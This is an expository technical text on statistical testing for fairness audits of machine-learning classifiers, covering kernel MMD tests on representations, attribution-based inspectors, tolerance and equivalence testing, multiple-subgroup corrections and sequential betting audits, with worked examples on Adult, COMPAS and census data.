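*MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) trains a network on Adult that turns each person's 114 inputs into 256 numbers, then 128, 64, 32 and finally 16. The auditor runs each audit record through the trained network up to the 16-number layer and stores that layer's output, the representation vector Z, with the person's group. The rest of the network, called the head, computes the score from Z alone. The auditor then uses a two-sample test to check whether the vectors for men and the vectors for women come from the same distribution.

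XGBoost and other tree models have no hidden layers, so an auditor can instead use a vector of feature attributions, which gives each feature's contribution to a person's score.

### What equal representations guarantee

The null hypothesis is that Z is independent of A. If it is true, every output computed from Z alone is also independent of A. To prove this, let t be the function that computes the output, and let B be any set of output values. The output falls in B exactly when Z falls in t⁻¹(B), the set of vectors that t maps into B. That set has the same probability in both groups, so

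P(t(Z) ∈ B | A = 1) = P(Z ∈ t⁻¹(B) | A = 1) = P(Z ∈ t⁻¹(B) | A = 0) = P(t(Z) ∈ B | A = 0)

If t is the decision, this is statistical parity, and it holds at every threshold. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) gives this result and a similar one for equalized odds. The guarantee also covers any head later trained on Z, provided it does not receive A.

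Scores can have the same distribution in both groups even when Z does not. Suppose Z has two coordinates. The first has the same distribution for men and women, and the second is 1 for every man and 0 for every woman. If the head gives the second coordinate a weight of zero, men and women have identical score distributions. A test comparing Z across the groups would correctly reject equality, but the rejection would not show that outcomes differ.

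### The maximum mean discrepancy

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and the t-test compare single numbers. For vectors, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar people are within groups and between them. Similarity comes from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that is usually larger when x and y are closer. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where the width σ sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. The squared MMD is

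MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

Here X and X′ are the vectors of two randomly chosen men, and Y and Y′ those of two randomly chosen women. If the groups have the same distribution, two people from one group are on average no more alike than two people from different groups, and the MMD is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. For yes-or-no decisions, the MMD is a constant times the statistical parity gap.

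Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, give an unbiased estimate for m men and n women:

Σ k(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) / [m(m − 1)] + Σ k(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) / [n(n − 1)] − 2 Σ k(Xᵢ, Yⱼ) / (mn)

The first two sums leave out pairs with i = j. Each vector is perfectly similar to itself, so including those pairs would push the estimate upward.

Under the null hypothesis, the estimate multiplied by the sample size approaches an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables. The weights depend on the data and the kernel, so no standard table gives the cutoff. The auditor can instead find it by shuffling the group labels, as in the permutation tests described earlier. Shuffling doesn't change the similarities between people, so the auditor computes them once and regroups them after each shuffle. The permutation test is exact, as it is for the Wasserstein distance.

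### How the kernel affects the test

A permutation test controls Type I errors for any kernel fixed in advance, but its power depends heavily on the kernel. Ni and Huo give the extreme case of a kernel that is zero everywhere, which makes the MMD zero for any two distributions. With the linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, the test detects only differences between means.

The result also depends on the width of the Gaussian kernel. In the earlier example, half of the men score 0.1 and half 0.9, while half of the women score 0.4 and half 0.6. The squared MMD is 0.93 with σ = 0.2 but only 0.0000017 with σ = 10, because the wider kernel treats all the scores as nearly identical. A kernel this wide responds almost entirely to the difference in means, which is zero here. With 100 people per group, chance differences between the sample means would typically contribute about ten times as much to the statistic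 as the real disparity, so the test would have almost no power. Units have a similar effect, because a coordinate that varies over thousands dominates one that varies between 0 and 1.

An auditor can search for the kernel that gives the test the most power, but must search on one part of the audit sample and run the test on another. Otherwise the search would pick out chance differences, and the test would reject a true null hypothesis too often.

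### MMD-B-Fair and block tests

Deka and Sutherland reverse this search. They train a network to minimize an MMD test's power to distinguish the protected groups, while preserving the test's ability to distinguish people with positive labels from those with negative ones. They also add an ordinary classification loss.

Minimizing the test's power is harder than maximizing it. Earlier work maximized the ratio of MMD² to its standard error and ignored the test's cutoff. Without the cutoff, the formula for the power never falls below 0.5, so it is poorly suited to training a network to hide group membership. Estimating the cutoff by permutation made training much slower, and the power still rarely fell below about 0.5.

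A block test avoids the problem. It splits the sample into b blocks, estimates MMD² in each one and averages the results. By the central limit theorem the average is approximately normal, so the cutoff at the 0.05 level is always 1.645 standard errors. If V is the variance of the estimate from one block and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, then

power ≈ Φ(√b · MMD² / √V − 1.645)

With 36 blocks and an MMD² equal to half of √V, the power is Φ(1.355), or 0.91. When the MMD is zero, the power is 0.05, the test's significance level. Deka and Sutherland use this formula only for training. They test the finished representations on the full sample at once, because block tests have less power.

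The training procedure computes the test's power for several kernel widths and penalizes the largest value. This discourages group differences in the network's representations at scales that a single kernel would miss.

The evaluation used Adult, COMPAS and Heritage Health, a set of insurance records grouped by age at first claim. New classifiers trained to predict the group from the method's representations did no better than always guessing the larger group. For two earlier methods, LAFTR and FCRL, such classifiers reached 100% accuracy even with strong regularization. An MMD test with a learned kernel, given 64 records at a time, was far more sensitive to remaining group information than classification accuracy was.

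Another experiment shows why that sensitivity matters. Deka and Sutherland trained representations on Heritage Health to predict the risk of death, then used them to predict five medical conditions. With the version of their method that targets statistical parity, the rate of positive predictions differed between age groups by 13 to 34 percentage points. A representation independent of age group would have produced no gap beyond sampling noise, by the first proof above.

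In the Adult test set, half of the people are women, and the chi-squared test for sex and income gives a statistic of 0.0 and a p-value of 1.0. In the census data, men are almost three times as likely as women to be high earners. A random split would practically never remove that association, so someone must have balanced the test set. Deka and Sutherland present the difference between training and test data as a check of robustness, but the fairness scores describe an artificial population in which sex and income are unrelated.

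### Classifier two-sample tests

The classifier two-sample test described earlier for scores also works for vectors. In the version from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (David Lopez-Paz and Maxime Oquab, 2016), the auditor trains a second model to predict A from Z on one part of the audit sample and rejects the null hypothesis if that model does better than chance on the other part.

The original test measures accuracy, which works badly when the groups differ in size. In the invented table of 3,000 people, 80% of the approved people and 64% of the refused people are men, so the most accurate way to guess someone's sex from the decision is to always say "man". This guess is right two thirds of the time, as it would be if the decisions were unrelated to sex. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) attributes the problem to ordinary classifiers minimizing the overall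 error, and proposes a different cutoff that gives both groups' errors equal weight.

Another solution is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the second model gives a randomly chosen man a higher predicted probability of being male than it gives a randomly chosen woman, with ties counted as half. For the decisions in the table, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap in approval rates, or 0.55.

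If Z is independent of A, the AUC in the population is 0.5 for any second model. The model's prediction is computed from Z alone, so it has the same distribution in both groups, and a man outranks a woman half of the time. In a held-out sample of n₁ men and n₀ women without ties, the AUC then has a standard deviation of

√[ (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀) ]

With 1,000 men and 500 women this is 0.016, so a one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects if the AUC exceeds 0.526.

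A poor second model reduces the test's power but does not cause false alarms. Splitting the sample also reduces power, and *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers these tests unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It adds that using accuracy reduces power because accuracy can take only a limited number of values.

### The Equal Treatment Inspector

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, apply the classifier test to Shapley values, a kind of feature attribution. To compute them, one starts from the average score in the population and fixes a person's features at their actual values one at a time, noting how much the expected score changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a linear model it is simply

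Sⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

Shapley values always add up to the person's score minus the average score. Unlike gradient alignment, they also work for tree models.

Mougan and colleagues define equal treatment as independence between the vector of attributions S and the protected attribute A. To test for it, the auditor divides the data into three parts and trains the classifier on the first, unless they already have one. The auditor then computes the attributions on the second part and trains a model called the Equal Treatment Inspector to predict A from them. Finally, the auditor measures the inspector's AUC on the third part. Mougan and colleagues prove that testing whether this AUC is 0.5 tests the null hypothesis of equal treatment. This follows from the argument above, with S in place of Z.

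Equal treatment in this sense implies statistical parity, because the score is the sum of the attributions plus a constant. This implication requires including every feature's attribution, but the published procedure leaves the protected attribute out of the inspector's inputs. The omission doesn't matter if the classifier does not receive A. But if a classifier scored people by sex alone, all the other attributions would be zero and the inspector would not detect the disparity.

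Mougan and colleagues prefer the Brunner-Munzel test to the better-known Mann-Whitney test for computing the p-value. They say the Mann-Whitney test assumes that the distribution of the inspector's predictions has the same shape in both groups. That assumption holds automatically under their null hypothesis, which is that the two distributions are identical. The Brunner-Munzel test is more useful for the confidence interval, which has to be valid when the groups differ.

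### Equal scores with different attributions

Mougan and colleagues construct a case in which the scores match but the attributions do not. The model adds two features, x₁ + x₂. For men, x₁ is uniform between −3 and −1, and x₂ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. For women, the two distributions are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so every threshold gives equal approval rates. But both features average 0 over the whole population, so the attributions equal the features themselves. The first averages −2 for men and 2 for women, and an inspector could identify almost everyone's sex. (The published calculation subtracts each group's own mean, which hides most of this difference. The attributions still differ in shape.)

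Conversely, an auditor who checks attributions one at a time can miss a difference in the model's outputs. In another of their examples, the model computes x₁ − x₂ from two independent coin flips coded 0 and 1, and a person belongs to group 1 if the flips match. Each attribution taken separately has the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in group 1 scores 0 and everyone in the other group scores −1 or 1. The inspector therefore has to use the whole vector of attributions.

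Like the classifier in the test on scores, the inspector has to be flexible enough to detect differences between the groups. Mougan and colleagues use logistic regression as the inspector in most of their experiments. In the coin-flip example, it would have an AUC of 0.5 because no weighted sum of the two attributions ranks one group above the other, whereas a decision tree could separate the groups perfectly.

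### Results on census data

The main experiments use the American Community Survey, a newer source of US census data than Adult. Mougan and colleagues trained XGBoost to predict high income, employment, a commute of more than 20 minutes, and whether a person had lived at the same address a year earlier. They then compared pairs of racial groups. The table gives six of the 36 comparisons, averaged over 100 resampled datasets.

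| Task | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from scores | Wasserstein distance between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian, other | 0.794 | 0.709 | 0.256 |
| Income | White, Black | 0.613 | 0.570 | 0.080 |
| Income | Black, mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 | 0.023 |
| Employment | White, other | 0.695 | 0.524 | 0.019 |
| Travel time | Asian, Black | 0.677 | 0.502 | 0.010 |
| Same address | Asian, mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 | 0.014 |

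The travel-time row is the clearest real case of similar scores with different attributions. Approval rates for Asian and Black people differ by an average of only one percentage point across all thresholds, but the inspector ranks a pair of people correctly 68% of the time.

In a separate set of tests on the income data, the AUC was between 0.598 and 0.795 for all nine pairs of groups, and every p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵. For randomly assigned groups, the AUC was 0.501, with a 95% interval of 0.494 to 0.507.

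The AUC depends on the inspector as well as the classifier. For one XGBoost classifier, it ranged from 0.634 with a decision tree as the inspector to 0.821 with logistic regression. Two audits are therefore comparable only if they use the same kind of inspector, trained in the same way.

Mougan and colleagues also use the inspector's coefficients to find the features behind unequal treatment, and single out education as a strong proxy on the income data. Their own formula is a reason for caution. For a linear classifier with independent features, the inspector's coefficient for feature j is approximately

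cov(xⱼ, A) / [βⱼ · var(xⱼ)]

The inspector's coefficient for a feature is inversely proportional to the classifier's coefficient βⱼ, so it can be large even when the feature hardly affects the score. Standardizing the attributions before training the inspector would remove this effect.

### When the encoding is harmless

Parikh and colleagues object to treating a representation as unfair just because it reveals group membership. A model that keeps only the features relevant to its task will still reveal the group if those features are more common in one group than another, as some symptoms are. They trained models on Adult and on Dutch census data in three ways: normally, with the representation Z made as independent of group membership A as possible, and with Z made as independent of A as possible among people with the same label. They then measured how well other models could predict the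 group from Z, with a score of 0.5 being about chance.

| Dataset and training | AUC for the label | Group prediction | Group prediction within labels | Statistical parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult, Z independent of A | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult, independent within labels | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
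| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, Z independent of A | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, independent within labels | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Results from the ordinary Dutch model support their objection. Among people with the same label, its representation predicts group membership well (0.77), but the equalized odds gap is only 0.05.

The Equal Treatment Inspector partly answers the objection because attributions are tied to the output. In the two-coordinate counterexample, the head's output does not depend on the second coordinate, so that coordinate's attribution is zero for everyone and the inspector cannot use it. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with three features, only one of them correlated with the protected attribute. When the label did not depend on that feature, an inspector trained on attributions had an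 AUC near 0.5, while one trained on the raw features gave a false positive. When the label did depend on it, the AUC from the attributions rose with the feature's correlation with the protected attribute.

But the AUC does not measure how much the encoding affects the model's outputs. If the head gave the second coordinate a weight of 0.001 instead of zero, scores and approval rates would hardly change, but the attributions would reveal everyone's sex, and a decision tree used as the inspector would reach an AUC of 1.

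The name "equal treatment" is also open to dispute. In a linear model, each attribution is the feature shifted and multiplied by its coefficient, so the attributions are independent of A only if the features the model uses are. A lender who scores every applicant's education and job tenure by the same rule would fail the test if women tended to have more education and men longer tenure, even if their total scores were the same.

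Ferrara, a coauthor of the 2023 paper, restates the method in the 2026 thesis as a measure of "explanation disparity" and repeats the census results. The thesis's version of the paper omits the theorem but keeps the lemma behind it. An inspector that beats chance is evidence only that the attributions have different distributions across groups, which can happen when a lender applies one rule to everybody. Ferrara makes the stronger claim that this result proves the model treats groups differently, even if outcome rates are identical.

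Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, compare attributions only between similar people from the two groups, using the MMD and a permutation test. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that on eight real datasets, including Adult, models could be fair by this measure but unfair in their outcomes, or the reverse. Under Mougan and colleagues' definition, a model with fair attributions cannot have unfair outcomes. A model can have both under this measure because matching removes differences in the features themselves. If two people match on every feature the classifier receives, their attributions are identical whatever the classifier does. The rule that approves everyone who works more than 50 hours a week could therefore pass this test too.

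### Conditioning on the true label

The suitable null hypothesis for equalized odds is that Z is independent of A among people with the same label. If that is true, the earlier proof applies within each label, so the classifier meets equalized odds. A test of whether Z is independent of A that ignores the label is wrong here, because a classifier that labels everyone correctly meets equalized odds but can still violate statistical parity.

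To test for equalized odds, the auditor can compute the squared MMD separately for people with positive and negative labels, add the two values, and shuffle group membership only among people with the same label. This gives one exact p-value for both labels. The equalized-odds version of MMD-B-Fair likewise adds the power of the two separate tests during training. With the classifier test, the auditor trains and evaluates a second model within each label.

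Conditioning leaves fewer people for each comparison. The invented table has 400 men and 100 women with positive labels. If the auditor holds out half of them, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects only when the AUC exceeds 0.575, compared with 0.526 for the whole sample.

Enforcing the wrong kind of independence can make equalized odds worse. In a table from Parikh and colleagues, making Z nearly independent of A on the Dutch data cut the statistical parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Enforcing independence within each label instead gave an equalized odds gap of 0.03, with almost no loss of predictive performance.

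Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in the first case. In each group, the approval rate can differ from the rate of positive labels by at most the error rate. So if the approval rates are equal, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. In the Adult census data, where 30% of men and 11% of women are high earners, that minimum is 19 percentage points.

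Independence within labels can also be too strict. Parikh and colleagues give the example of a disease that tends to be more severe in one group. Among people who have the disease, an accurate representation of severity would differ between the groups, so the test would reject independence. Forcing the representations to match would give the same vector to patients from different groups whose illness differs in severity.

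## Tolerated differences, many subgroups and repeated audits

Most of the tests described so far check whether a difference between groups is exactly zero. For a trained classifier it hardly ever is, and a large enough sample makes any nonzero difference significant. If the population approval rates are 0.200 and 0.205, a test at the 0.05 level has a 90% chance of rejecting statistical parity with about 136,000 people in each group. A national insurer could easily have that many records.

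*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) warns that in large administrative datasets such a test would flag models whose disparity is within a regulator's tolerance. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for health insurers, uses the two-proportion z-test only for initial screening and bases its main finding on a confidence interval and a tolerance band.

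### Two null hypotheses about a tolerance

Let g be the true gap, measured in a direction chosen beforehand, and ε the tolerance. The auditor can test either of two null hypotheses:

- **g ≤ ε.** Rejecting this certifies a violation.
- **g ≥ ε.** Rejecting this supports compliance.

In a large sample, a single 90% confidence interval gives the results of both tests at the 0.05 level, because it leaves 5% on each side. We reject g ≤ ε if the whole interval lies above ε, and g ≥ ε if the whole interval lies below ε. In the invented table of 3,000 people, the gap is 0.10 and the 90% interval runs from 0.079 to 0.121.

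| Tolerance | g ≤ ε | g ≥ ε | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Rejected | Not rejected | Violation |
| 0.10 | Not rejected | Not rejected | Undecided |
| 0.15 | Not rejected | Rejected | Compliance |

For the sample of 30 people, the 90% interval is −0.11 to 0.31, so with a tolerance of ε = 0.10 the auditor can reject neither g ≤ ε nor g ≥ ε. The classifier then passes by default if the auditor chose g ≤ ε as the null hypothesis and fails by default if the auditor chose g ≥ ε. Under the first choice, a developer could avoid a finding of violation by supplying very little data.

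*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* therefore recommends equivalence testing, which puts the burden of proof on the firm. This usually involves two one-sided tests, with null hypotheses g ≥ ε and g ≤ −ε, and the model passes only if both tests reject. Each test can use the full 0.05 level because a false pass requires both to reject. Del Barrio and colleagues reversed the hypotheses in the same way for distances between score distributions. The tolerance version of the projection test instead looks for violations.

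Showing compliance with a strict tolerance takes a lot of data. If both groups have a true approval rate of 0.20, the auditor needs about 1,400 people per group for a 90% chance of showing that the gap is within 0.05 in either direction. With a tolerance of 0.01, the auditor needs about 35,000 per group.

### Certifying violations and screening for them

In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (October 2026), Tang and colleagues start from the null hypothesis that the gap is between 0 and ε, and distinguish two objectives. Violation certification is for formal findings, where a false accusation is harmful. Sensitivity screening is for early warnings, where missing a violation is worse than raising an extra alert. Both use empirical likelihood, the reweighting method described earlier, to compare a group's average with a reference value.

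The certification statistic compares how well the data fit a gap within the tolerance ε with how well they fit any gap of zero or more. It is zero if the estimated gap is within ε. Otherwise, in large samples, it is about the square of the number of standard errors by which the estimate exceeds ε.

As in the projection test with a tolerance, the auditor sets the cutoff for the least favorable point, a true gap of exactly ε, where false alarms are most likely. If the true gap is ε, the estimate falls below ε half of the time and the statistic is zero. The other half of the time, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The cutoff at the 0.05 level is therefore the value that such a variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71, or 1.645². In large samples this is an ordinary one-sided test that certifies a violation when the estimate is more than 1.645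 standard errors above the tolerance. (Tang and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their earlier paper to tolerances with different limits in each direction, where both limits are least favorable points.)

Suppose the standard error is 0.013, as in the invented table, and the tolerance is 0.05. The test wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time if the true gap is 0.05, and less than 0.1% of the time if it is 0.03. If the true gap is 0.08, which is a real violation, the test detects it 74% of the time.

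To screen a group, the auditor splits it into halves and pairs people across them. The sums within pairs depend on the gap, but the differences average zero whatever the gap is, because both people come from the same group. The screening statistic always includes a test of the differences. It adds a test of the sums only if the estimated gap is more than 1.41 standard errors above the tolerance, which happens 8% of the time when the true gap equals the tolerance. In large samples, the more sensitive of the two versions raises an alarm 5% of the time for gaps well within the tolerance and 12.6% of the time at the tolerance itself.

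The test of differences contributes nothing useful, because it only detects whether two halves of the same group happen to differ. In effect, the more sensitive version is a one-sided test at the 8% level plus an unrelated 5% chance of an alarm. An ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would have the same false alarm rate when the true difference equals the tolerance, fewer false alarms when it is smaller and more power when it is larger. An auditor who wants early warnings can raise the significance level instead.

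### Testing many subgroups

If an auditor tests 20 subgroups at the 0.05 level, the tests are independent, and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Combining two sexes, five racial categories and three age bands already produces 30 intersectional groups.

Testing only the pair of groups with the largest gap does not avoid the problem, because the auditor has already compared all the pairs to find that one. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, therefore tests every pair and applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With m tests, the correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at or below 5%.

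The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the k groups with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.009 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor flags five groups without correction, four with Benjamini-Hochberg and one with Holm-Bonferroni.

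These corrections reduce power. With 20 two-sided tests, the ordinary Bonferroni correction raises the cutoff for z from 1.96 to 3.02, so the auditor needs about 1.9 times as many people to keep 80% power. The correction also enlarges the no-power zone that Ferrara describes. For a classifier that refuses 90% of people overall, the earlier Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gave a minimum group size of 35, with every member refused. Dividing the 0.025 in each tail by 20 gives 0.00125, which raises the minimum to 63, since 0.9⁶⁴ is about 0.0012 and 0.9⁶³ is about 0.0013.

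When an auditor cannot test a group, a disparity in that group remains possible. *KAISEN* (2026), a framework for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and does not treat an inconclusive result as evidence that there is no disparity. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the same problem in model training. Its method mainly penalizes disparities too large to be explained by chance, so it may leave a real disparity in a small subgroup uncorrected.

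Tang and colleagues prove that certification combined with Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate in large samples if the groups do not overlap and the reference value is known in advance. Their simulation used 1,000 records in 26 groups (about 38 per group), normally distributed outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, and a tolerance of 0.25.

| True gaps | Measure | Certification | More sensitive screening |
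|---|---|---|---|
| All groups at the tolerance | False discovery rate | 5% | 90% |
| Half at the tolerance, half 0.25 above it | False discovery rate | 4.4% | 15.5% |
| Half at the tolerance, half 0.25 above it | Violations found | 18.5% | 57.7% |

In the first row every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging at least one group. Certification did better than a t-test when outcomes were strongly skewed. When half of the groups were 0.10 above the tolerance, certification found 47% of the violations and the t-test found 13%. Both kept the false discovery rate below 5%.

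### Certified violations in COMPAS

Tang and colleagues applied the framework to the COMPAS gap in predictive parity discussed earlier, where a high-risk label was correct 3.8 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for white defendants. The certification test gave a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points. They concluded that the gap violates a 1-point tolerance at both 90% and 95% confidence, but found no certified violation of a 3-point tolerance.

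Like the interval in the earlier paper, these bounds leave out the sampling error in the white defendants' rate. ProPublica's counts give the following lower bounds with and without that error:

| Confidence | White rate treated as known | Both rates treated as estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% | 2.1 points | 0.6 points |

With both errors included, the difference exceeds the 1-point tolerance at 90% confidence but not at 95%. Tang and colleagues describe their bound as stronger than the 1.87 points from an earlier bootstrap audit, but it appears stronger partly because it leaves out one of these errors. The two-sided 90% interval is 0.6 to 7.1 points, so the data show neither violation of a 3-point tolerance nor compliance with it.

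Some subgroup gaps are much larger. Among Black men under 25, a high-risk label was correct at least 7.95 points more often than among white defendants. Among white women, it was correct less often than the average for everyone labeled high-risk, by at least 15.42 points for those under 25 and at least 12.06 points for those over 45. The figure for women over 45 is based on 27 people. Each figure is a separate 90% bound, not corrected for the number of subgroups. The theorem on false discoveries does not cover these results because the subgroups overlap with broader groups in the same analysis and the reference values are estimates. An auditor should check the largest gaps on new data.

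### Checking results as the data arrive

A deployed classifier produces new decisions every day, and an auditor may repeat the test on all the data so far after each batch, stopping at the first significant result. Each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. With equally spaced tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis is about 14% after five tests and 25% after 20, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

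Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this problem with a test in the form of a game. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the classifier is fair. In each round one man and one woman receive decisions D₁ and D₀, and the wealth changes to

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ(D₁ − D₀)]

The auditor must choose the stake λ before seeing the two decisions. With λ = 0.4, an approved man and a refused woman multiply the wealth by 1.4, the reverse multiplies it by 0.6, and two equal decisions leave it unchanged. Under statistical parity, the two unequal outcomes are equally likely, so the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then implies that the wealth has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The auditor can check after every pair and reject parity as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Statisticians call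 this wealth an e-value, and *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the theory behind e-values as the period's most technically novel development.

If the approval rates are 0.20 and 0.10, the best stake is about 0.38. The wealth grows by about 2% per pair and typically reaches 20 after about 150 pairs. The auditor does not know the best stake, so Chugg and colleagues update the stake using earlier rounds, and reaching 20 takes longer. In their experiments on credit, census and insurance data, repeating a permutation test without correction produced far too many false alarms. Halving the significance level each time the test was repeated fixed this, but the corrected test took longer than betting to detect unfair models.

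To allow a tolerance, the auditor replaces D₁ − D₀ with D₁ − D₀ − ε, plays a second game in the other direction, and rejects if either wealth reaches 40. (The published range for λ includes negative stakes. These would make the wealth grow when the gap is well within the tolerance, so the auditor has to exclude them.)

For equalized odds, the auditor can play separate games for people with positive and negative labels. Conditioning on a continuous quantity is harder. For example, an auditor testing whether car insurance prices depend on race after accounting for neighborhood risk will find almost no two customers with exactly the same risk. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, cite a proof that no test in this setting can control Type I error for every continuous distribution and still have useful power. Their test estimates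 how race and price each vary with risk, then bets on any remaining association between them. Its error control is only approximate when it has to estimate these relationships from the data.

### Auditing with a limited number of queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for each query or work within a query limit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests whether a gap in approval rates exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, using at most 4,000 queries. After each query, the auditor finds the best-fitting pair of approval rates with a gap above 0.05 and the best-fitting pair with a gap of 0.05 or less. The auditor stops and reports a violation if the data are at least 16 times as probable under the first pair as under the second, or compliance if they are at least 4.75 times as probable under the second as under the first. If the queries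 run out before either happens, the result is inconclusive.

They ran each audit 20 times on neural networks that predict high income from Adult and from American Community Survey (ACS) data. These are the results for one network on each dataset, with sex as the protected attribute:

| Dataset and criterion | True gap | Average queries | Violation | Compliance | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
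| Adult, statistical parity | 0.172 | 191 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ACS, statistical parity | 0.092 | 2,349 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 0.020 | 2,711 | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.075 | 2,751 | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Gaps near the tolerance take many more queries to settle. Testing a fixed, larger sample gave the right answer in every run for equal opportunity on Adult, but it could not have been wrong, because it used all 3,362 records with positive labels, the same records that define the true gap.

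Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim exact control of Type I errors. The classical proof for such thresholds covers two hypotheses with fixed probabilities, but here the auditor refits the rates after every query. In large samples, a ratio of 16 means the estimate is 2.35 standard errors above the tolerance. If the true gap equalled the tolerance, a single check would raise a false alarm about 1% of the time, but this auditor checks up to 4,000 times. For another ACS network, whose equal opportunity gap was only 0.0085, the audit wrongly found a violation in two of 20 runs.

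Access to the network's log-odds cut the average number of queries needed to test statistical parity on ACS from 2,349 to 708. However, this version compares average log-odds against a separate tolerance, so it tests a different null hypothesis. It was also mostly inconclusive for equal opportunity on ACS, where the version based on decisions usually reached a conclusion.

### Comparing several groups in one query

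In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the auditor submits one person from each group at a time, and the model's owner returns only the differences between the model's decisions for them. With two groups, each answer is −1, 0 or 1, and the average over random pairs is the statistical parity gap.

To save queries, the auditor starts with a set of candidate functions that predict these answers, discards any that prove wrong, and asks only about combinations on which the remaining candidates disagree. The method depends on the set containing the true function. On COMPAS, the error in the estimated gap was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier method limited to two groups and linear classifiers. The method produces an estimate rather than a p-value, but an auditor with a guaranteed error bound could certify a violation when the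 estimated gap exceeds the tolerance by more than that bound.

The owner may also lie. To handle this, one version of the method has the auditor ask about several similar combinations and take the most common answer. When the owner could falsify answers with a probability of 0.40, the error on COMPAS rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, averaged over five runs. The error of a method that reconstructs the whole model rose from 0 to 0.074.

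Ajarra and Basu also argue that their queries protect the owner's model by hiding individual decisions. The protection is partial because only an answer of 0 hides anything. An answer of 1 means that the classifier approved the first person and refused the second. If four groups each have an approval rate of 0.20, 59% of random queries would reveal all four decisions.

### Auditing after a model update

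An owner may want to replace a model without losing the result of its audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, have the auditor take a set of possible replacements and identify those whose statistical parity gap is close to the audited model's. This is another multiple-testing problem, since one of many candidates may match the old gap in the sample by chance. For m candidates, an accuracy of η and an error probability of δ, their sample-size bound is proportional to

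(18/η²) · ln(8m/δ)

With η and δ both 0.05, the expression is about 37,000 for one candidate and 86,000 for 1,000 candidates, so adding candidates increases it much less than improving the accuracy does.

They tested the method with 1,000 samples, replacing a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They report that the error in the estimated gap stayed below their tolerance of 0.005, but their summary of results gives errors of 0.023 for COMPAS and 0.008 for student performance data. A matching gap also gives limited assurance, because an unfair model's approved replacement will be about as unfair, and two models with the same statistical parity gap can differ widely in equal opportunity.

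The betting test can continue through a model update, because its null hypothesis is that the gap is zero at all times. A rejection shows that some version was unfair, but not necessarily the current one, since the wealth may have built up under an earlier model. To test the current version alone, the auditor has to restart the test with a wealth of 1. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so an auditor who wants to limit the chance of any false alarm to 5% over the life of the system must divide that 5% among the versions.

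## Comparing results across datasets

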